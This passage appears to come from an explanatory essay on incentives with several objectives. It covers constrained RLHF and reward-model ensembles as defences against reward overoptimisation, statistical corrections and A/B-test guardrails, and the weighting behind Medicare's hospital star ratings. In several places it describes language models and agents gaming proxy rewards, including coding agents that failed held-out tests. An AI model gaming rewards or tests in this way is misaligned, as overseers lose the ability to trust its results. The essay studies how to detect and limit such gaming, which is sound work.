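A weight determines how much of one outcome can make up for a loss in another, while a constraint sets a limit on an outcome. For example, the health authority could pay for short waits only in months when the average consultation lasts at least ten minutes. Staff could then no longer earn the bonus by cutting the average below ten minutes, but they would have a reason to aim for exactly ten.

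Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested constraints on GPT-2, an older, smaller language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply resembled what the person had actually said next, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results by averaging other measures of wording and variety. As training increased either reward, this average rose and then fell, and they call the reward's value at the peak its *proxy point*. When they used both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks, so a developer can't safely set each reward's limit separately.

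Their method lets the weights change during training. If $v_i$ is the current value of reward $i$, $\theta_i$ its proxy point and $v_0$ the main objective, training works on

$$v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i).$$

In one version, $v_0$ is higher the closer the model stays to its starting point. The weight $\mu_i$ grows while reward $i$ is below its target and shrinks once the reward passes it. If the target is only a minimum, the weight can't fall below zero, so the reward may still drift past its proxy point as training raises the other reward. If the target is exact, the weight can turn negative and push the reward back down.

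Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the evaluation score. But they needed that score to find the proxy points, so it was not a fully independent check. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that the weights adjusted slowly and stayed high for too long after a reward had met its target.

Other researchers constrain harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises an approach in which developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm within a limit. But an average can hide a bad case. With a limit of 0.1, a model could give 99 answers that score 0 for harm and one that scores 10. Some newer methods therefore require the limit to hold with high confidence.

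*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual mathematical guarantee applies to an average over the versions a model passes through in training, which nobody can deploy. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. All these methods use a trained model's harm score in training, so developers still need a separate check on harm.

### Several reward models at once

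An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. If four models score a bad answer 0.2 and a fifth scores it 0.9, the median is still 0.2.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built two types of ensemble, each with five reward models. In the first type, the models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the random choices made when learning people's preferences. In the second, their initial training differed too, which made them more varied. The researchers used a single reward model and each type of ensemble to choose the best of several summaries of online posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with the single reward model, 87.3% with the first type of ensemble and 90% with the second.

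But every model in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models disagree usefully about borderline answers, but can all make the same error about answers unlike any in their training data.

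A judge that wasn't trained on the same preference data detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. An evaluator shouldn't count five measures as five independent checks if they all come from models trained on the same data.

Ensembles also take more computing. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less because the models share most of their parameters, though sharing may also make their mistakes more alike. *PIRA* (2025), which promotes a competing method, argues that ensembles give only partial protection and that constraints often keep a model from learning as much as it could.

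### Undisclosed weights

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a pay scheme in which the employer commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task. The worker doesn't know which formula will apply and so has a reason to work on both tasks, just as students who don't know which questions an exam will contain have to study the whole syllabus.

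Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. One will pay £3 an hour and the other £1, and a coin toss will decide which. Ten hours on a single task earn either £30 or £10, while five hours on each earn £20 for certain. Both choices average £20, so a worker who dislikes risk will tend to divide the time evenly. Someone who doesn't mind risk will do whichever task is easier.

Workers want higher pay for bearing the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly stated scheme is always better than a secret one if workers have no private knowledge of which task they find easier, if they aren't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for a balance between the tasks. Secrecy can be better when, for example, workers only slightly prefer one task. These results come from a model, not from observed workplaces. Manheim adds that secrecy can make a scheme seem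 unfair and that the law may require openness.

The idea doesn't carry over easily to AI training. A program trained to maximise its average reward is like the worker who doesn't mind risk, so choosing the weights at random for each answer would have much the same effect as using the average weights every time.

### Weaker rewards, and channels left unrewarded

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests the simpler remedy of weakening the incentives on every task, including those that are easy to measure. In the clinic model, halving the bonus halves its effect, whether that effect is harmful or beneficial. A weaker reward is clearly better only when the damage grows faster than the benefit, as it did when OpenAI's researchers optimised language models against a reward model. A gentler four-hour limit in England might have distorted fewer admissions but also saved fewer lives.

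The remaining option is to track some measures without rewarding them. This option is the best supported by the cases, since unrewarded measures exposed the Kenyan exam practice and the coding agents' failures on held-out tests. But leaving a measure unrewarded doesn't protect the underlying outcome, as the unpublished quality measures at American nursing homes showed. Someone also has to look at the results and be willing to change the policy.

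A developer could combine these remedies by rewarding correct answers, limiting harm with a constraint, and keeping a held-out test to judge the result. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines weights for aims that developers are willing to trade against each other with constraints for requirements they are not willing to trade.

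### The cost of measuring more

Hospitals already complain that they have too much to report. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* drew on interviews with staff at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and counted 162 quality metrics there in 2018. Preparing and reporting them took an estimated 108,478 hours, about a year's work for 54 full-time staff. The staff time cost $5,038,218 and outside suppliers another $602,731, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Quantify Cost of Hospital Quality Metrics*, and none of that money went toward improving care.

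Two types of metric accounted for nearly 90% of the staff costs. The 96 metrics based on insurance claims cost about $37,554 each per year, and the 26 that required staff to read patients' charts cost about $33,871 each, as HealthLeaders reports. Metrics that came from electronic records cost far less. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study at Johns Hopkins Suggests Quality Improvement of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider reducing the total number of metrics.

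That is a good argument against rewarding 162 things, but a weaker one against tracking a few outcomes without rewarding them. A metric that determines each hospital's payment has to be accurate for every hospital, while an outcome used to judge the whole policy can be measured in a sample of patients. To estimate a rate of about 20% to within 2 percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 1,500 randomly chosen patients. Doing this separately for 2,000 hospitals would take about 3 million patients. Ying and colleagues used records that Medicare already held, so their unrewarded measures required no new reports from hospitals.

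A badly designed incentive can still do harm when data is cheaper to collect. Teymourifar (2026) reviews the literature in *Technological advancements and the use of key performance indicators in hospital management* and concludes that broader sets of indicators may reduce manipulation, but that incentive design and the way hospitals are run remain decisive.

### Whether several objectives amount to none

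The economist Michael Jensen argued that a manager told to maximise several things at once has no objective. Cutting prices, for example, may increase a firm's market share but reduce its profit. A manager told to maximise both has no basis for choosing a price, and can defend almost any result by pointing to whichever number improved.

Jensen's argument applies to the instructions people receive, and a tracked outcome needn't be an instruction. The clinic's staff can earn a bonus for one number while the authority tracks three others. A constraint also avoids the contradiction, because "shorten waits while keeping consultations above ten minutes" gives staff one thing to improve and one limit to respect. Where several outcomes do carry rewards, Jensen is right that someone must specify how to trade them off, but that isn't enough. Verma's agent had a single total to maximise, with every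 trade-off specified in advance, and it still became less accurate.

The objection is stronger against the evaluator, who may find that one outcome improved and another got worse. Sometimes the people in charge want different things, and Manheim warns that a metric that hides such a conflict is often worse than no metric. The health authority has to decide how much careful examination is worth compared with a shorter wait. If it doesn't, the clinic's staff will decide when they respond to the bonus.

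## Reaching a verdict from several outcomes

Before the health authority can weigh shorter waits against less careful examinations, it needs to know whether both changes are real. The more outcomes it tracks, the more likely it is that at least one will seem to change by chance.

### False alarms

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose the authority tracks ten independent outcomes and the bonus affects none of them. Each has a 95% chance of raising no false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

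$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, each must meet a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to 4.9%. But the correction also makes real changes easier to miss. A study large enough to detect a given harm 80% of the time at the usual threshold would detect it only about 50% of the time with ten outcomes, and about 31% of the time with 50. An evaluator who wants a policy to look safe could therefore add 40 irrelevant outcomes and correct for all of them.

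A milder method limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of announced findings that are false. The evaluator lists the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce results at least this large) from smallest to largest. With ten outcomes, the threshold is 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the next, then 1.5%, and so on up to 5%. The evaluator finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.1. Five results are significant without a correction, four with the milder method, and one with Bonferroni. Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm could overturn the decision, while the milder method is better for finding channels to examine further.

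Both corrections depend on how many outcomes the evaluator examined. An evaluator who tests 40 outcomes the policy did not affect has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, and correcting for only the ten most striking results would not remove the problem. Registering the outcomes in advance settles how many there are.

*Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (Anderson, 2008) re-examined three influential American trials of early childhood programmes. Girls gained substantially in the short and long term, but boys had no significant long-term benefits. Analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests had made these conclusions look ambiguous. Anderson advises researchers to declare which tests belong together, then either combine the outcomes or report p-values both with and without a correction.

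An evaluator who names outcomes in advance can still follow up on a surprise, such as the GPT-4o testers' unease, by collecting new data and testing for the problem in those data.

### Combining outcomes into an index

Combining related outcomes into a *summary index* leaves only one result to test. The evaluator first reverses the sign of any outcome for which a lower number is better. Next, they subtract the comparison group's average from each outcome and divide by that group's standard deviation, then average the results across outcomes. In an invented example, the authority compares clinics that have a bonus with a comparison group of clinics that don't.

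| Outcome | Clinics without a bonus: average (SD) | Clinics with a bonus: average | Improvement in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 12 minutes (4) | 10 minutes | −0.5 |
| Patients' rating of their care, out of 10 | 7.0 (1.5) | 7.6 | +0.4 |
| Patients who return within a week, per 100 | 8 (2) | 7 | +0.5 |
| **Index** | | | **+0.13** |

An evaluator can use an index to detect a small improvement that appears in many outcomes. If a policy improves four independent outcomes by 0.2 SD each, their average varies half as much by chance as any one of them, so the evaluator needs only a quarter of the sample that a single outcome would require. The advantage shrinks if the outcomes rise and fall together.

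The index can also hide a loss, such as the two minutes missing from each consultation in the table. Averaging over groups of people can do the same. Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, used summary indices to study an American programme that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in poor public housing. Four to seven years later, adults offered vouchers were not significantly healthier physically or more self-sufficient economically, but their mental health was substantially better. Girls' mental health had also improved, while boys had worse mental health than boys whose families had not been offered vouchers. An average over all the children would have hidden both effects.

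An index also contains weights that may be unintended. Suppose 5% of patients die, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and patients rate their care on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. One extra death per 100 patients then lowers the death component by 0.046 SD. A 0.9-point rise in the average rating would offset this. Few people would accept that exchange, so the authority should judge deaths separately from the index.

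### Guardrails

Technology companies often have to judge several outcomes at once in A/B tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change. In the paper's example, Spotify wants people to play more music. It uses podcast listening as a guardrail, because the change might increase music listening only by drawing people away from podcasts.

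A change passes a guardrail only if the data give good evidence that any harm is smaller than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is a 2% fall in podcast listening. If the plausible effects range from −1.5% to +0.5%, the change passes. If they range from −3% to +2%, it fails because a loss of more than 2% is still plausible, even though the data don't establish any harm.

This strictness has a cost when there are several guardrails, because a change must pass them all. Suppose each has 80% *power*, meaning that a harmless change passes it 80% of the time. If there are five and they are independent, a harmless change passes all of them only

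$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of the time. With ten, the figure is under 11%. To pass five together 80% of the time, a harmless change needs about a 96% chance of passing each.

Schultzberg and colleagues get nearly the same figure with a method that also works when guardrails are correlated. They divide the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails, so 20% shared among five gives 4% each. If the change must also improve a success metric, they divide by six, so each test needs about 96.7% power. Raising a guardrail's power from 80% to 96% takes roughly 87% more users for the same margin. A health authority that can't recruit more clinics will have to choose fewer guardrails or accept wider margins.

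If an improvement in any one success metric is enough to approve a change, each added metric gives the change another chance to pass by luck, so their significance thresholds need a Bonferroni correction. Guardrails don't need the correction, because adding one gives a harmful change no extra chance of approval.

Spotify also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that checks on the experiment itself find no fault, such as the wrong number of users in one group. The first condition matters because a change can pass a guardrail and still do clear harm, for instance if its plausible effects on podcasts range from −1.5% to −0.5%. But these checks can also stop a good change by chance. If they are allowed to do so 5% of the time in total, the power each test needs in the same example rises to 97.4%.

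Losses within the allowed margin can also add up. If a company releases ten changes that each reduce podcast listening by 1.5%, and its experiments are too small to detect the losses, listening falls by 14%. The company therefore has to check the total from time to time.

### Break-even weights and dominance

Guardrails can't settle every case in which one outcome clearly improves and another clearly gets worse. In the clinic where the two tasks compete, promptness rose by 0.8 and careful examination fell by 0.4, so the bonus is worth keeping only if $w$, the value of careful examination relative to promptness, is less than 2. We call 2 the *break-even weight*. Managers who disagree about whether $w$ is 0.5 or 1.5 can still agree to keep the bonus. If some think it is 1.5 and others think it is 3, they disagree about what the clinic is for, and more data on waiting times won't resolve that.

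The break-even weight is only as precise as the estimates behind it. If careful examination could have fallen by 0.2 to 0.6, the break-even weight lies between about 1.3 and 4, and the authority should publish that range. If the bonus also causes a loss of 0.2 on another outcome, and the authority gives that outcome a weight of $u$, the bonus is worth keeping only when $0.4w + 0.2u$ is less than 0.8.

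We don't need weights to compare two options when one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every channel and better on at least one. In the clinic where the tasks help each other, the bonus improved both promptness and careful examination, so it dominates having no bonus as long as the padding does no harm.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of outcomes grows. If each outcome is equally likely to favour either of two policies, one dominates in half of cases with two outcomes, but in only one case in 512 with ten. Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, proves that under simple conditions, a hospital with the best score on a single measure counts as fully efficient even if it is the worst on all the others. Dominance can therefore rule out some poor options, but it can't rank those that remain.

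A more practical version allows for small differences by letting the authority prefer an option that is clearly better on something important and passes a guardrail on everything else. In Pakistan, pay based on managers' ratings nearly dominated pay based on test scores, falling short by only 0.006 SD on the tests themselves. Under strict dominance, that tiny difference would have been enough to stop the authority from preferring ratings-based pay.

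### How weights decide Medicare's hospital stars

Few hospitals dominate one another, so any overall ranking depends on weights. Medicare's agency, CMS, has given most American hospitals between one and five stars since July 2016. It originally sorted its quality measures into seven groups. Mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience each made up 22% of a hospital's score, while effectiveness, timeliness and the use of medical imaging made up 4% each, according to Chicago Booth's *Hospital ratings are deeply flawed. Can they be fixed?*

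CMS chose those weights openly, but left the weights within each group to a *latent variable model*. The model assumes that a single hidden quality $f$ lies behind all of a hospital's results in a group:

$$y_i = \nu_i + \delta_i f + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the hospital's result on measure $i$, $\nu_i$ is the average result, $\delta_i$ describes how closely the measure follows the hidden quality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. In the simplest case, each measure's weight is proportional to $\delta_i/\sigma_i^2$, so a measure that appears to follow the hidden quality closely gets far more weight than the rest.

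Suppose a group has eight measures on a common scale, so that $\sigma_i^2 = 1-\delta_i^2$. If $\delta$ is 0.99 for one measure and 0.15 for the other seven, that one measure receives 98% of the weight. According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago claimed that CMS's safety group had this problem, with one of the eight safety measures accounting for about 98% of a hospital's performance in the group.

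For the first few editions, the dominant measure was PSI-90, which combines several kinds of harm, including falls and infections. In the ratings due in July 2018, the weight shifted to complications after hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients. Rush learned from an advance notice that it would drop from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. It reported its analysis to CMS in May 2018, as Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* describes.

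CMS postponed the release until February 2019. By then PSI-90 was dominant again, and Rush received four stars, according to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*. A CMS official had attributed the earlier changes to an update to the agency's PSI-90 calculation. That may be right, but the criticism still applies, because such an update can alter the correlations that determine the weights.

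Rush had an obvious interest in discrediting a bad rating, but Adelman shows that the model can produce such jumps by itself. In one of his examples, measures A and B are correlated, as are C and D, but the two pairs are unrelated to each other. The model puts all the weight on the pair with the stronger correlation, even if the difference is slight. Suppose a hospital scores 80 on A and B and 40 on C and D, then improves to 85 and 50. If the correlation between C and D has meanwhile become the stronger one nationally, the hospital's score falls from 80 to 50, even though it improved on all four measures.

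The assumption of a single hidden quality also fitted the data poorly. That quality typically explained only 20% to 40% of the variation within a group, whereas analysts generally look for at least 70%.

### A simpler average and a safety limit

For the 2021 ratings, CMS replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each group, a change that a National Quality Forum expert panel had supported. It also merged the three smallest groups into one, which now makes up 12% of the score (Advisory Board, 2026). U.S. News & World Report, which publishes rival rankings, made a similar change to its ratings of procedures and conditions in 2025 (*2025-2026 Best Hospitals Procedures Conditions Methodology*, 2025).

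A simple average has its own faults. *Statistical methodology classifying units basis multiple related measures* criticizes raw averages for ignoring correlations and missing data, which a latent variable model can handle. If two measures record almost the same thing, for example, an average counts it twice. Ratings also remain volatile for small hospitals that report few measures, according to the American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022). But hospitals can now calculate in advance how much each measure counts, and they no longer lose stars because a correlation shifted elsewhere.

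Adelman proposed giving each hospital the weights that favour it most, within limits that make measures count for more when they affect more patients. Under reasonable conditions, a hospital that improved relative to all others would then score higher. But a patient comparing two hospitals would see scores based on different weights.

Even when the weights are public, they still determine which hospital ranks higher. Suppose one hospital is 1 SD above average on safety, another is 1.5 SD above average on timely and effective care, and both are average on everything else. Under CMS's current weights, the safer hospital leads 0.22 to 0.18. If all five groups counted equally, it would trail 0.20 to 0.30. Real ratings disagree as much. In 2019, *U.S. News* ranked Johns Hopkins Hospital third in the country, while CMS gave it three stars, although Chicago Booth notes that the rating organisations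 use mostly the same data.

Averaging also let some hospitals earn five stars with safety scores in the lowest quarter. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025) adds a limit. In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can have at most four stars. From 2027, every such hospital will lose one star, unless it has only one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

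Using 2024 data, CMS estimated that the four-star limit would lower the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the one-star cut would lower the ratings of 459, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. The limit resembles a guardrail, but like the readmission penalty, it compares hospitals with one another instead of with a fixed standard, so a quarter of them will always fall in the lowest quarter.

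### A procedure for reaching a decision

An evaluator can use these methods in the following order.

1. Write down the goal and the decision to be made, such as whether to keep, change or end the bonus.
2. Before seeing any results, name a few channels and the comparison group. Decide which outcomes to weigh against each other and which to use as guardrails, with a margin for each.
3. Check whether the study is large enough for a harmless policy to pass all the guardrails together.
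4. When the results arrive, check whether the policy changed who was counted or how staff kept the records.
5. Report every named outcome with its confidence interval, and correct for the number of tests. If there is an index, show its parts and the results for important groups of people.
6. If the policy clearly breaches a guardrail, change or end it. If the result is too uncertain to pass or fail, collect more data before expanding the policy.
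7. If one option dominates the others, choose it. Otherwise, calculate the break-even weight and ask the people responsible for the goal which side of it they are on.

Sometimes the rewarded metric is enough to judge a policy. It may already include the costs of doing the work badly, as it did at Safelite once installers had to repair their own faulty work. Or people may have no practical way to improve it except by serving the policy's goal. And when a trial is cheap, brief and easy to reverse, a full evaluation may cost more than the mistake it would prevent.

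One metric is also enough when no plausible result on the other outcomes would change the decision. Suppose the authority has confirmed that promptness rose by 0.8 and is confident that careful examination fell by no more than 0.1. Suppose also that nobody values a unit of careful examination at more than three units of promptness. The loss is then worth at most 0.3 units of promptness, so the goal has risen by at least 0.5, and the authority can keep the bonus without measuring careful examination more precisely.
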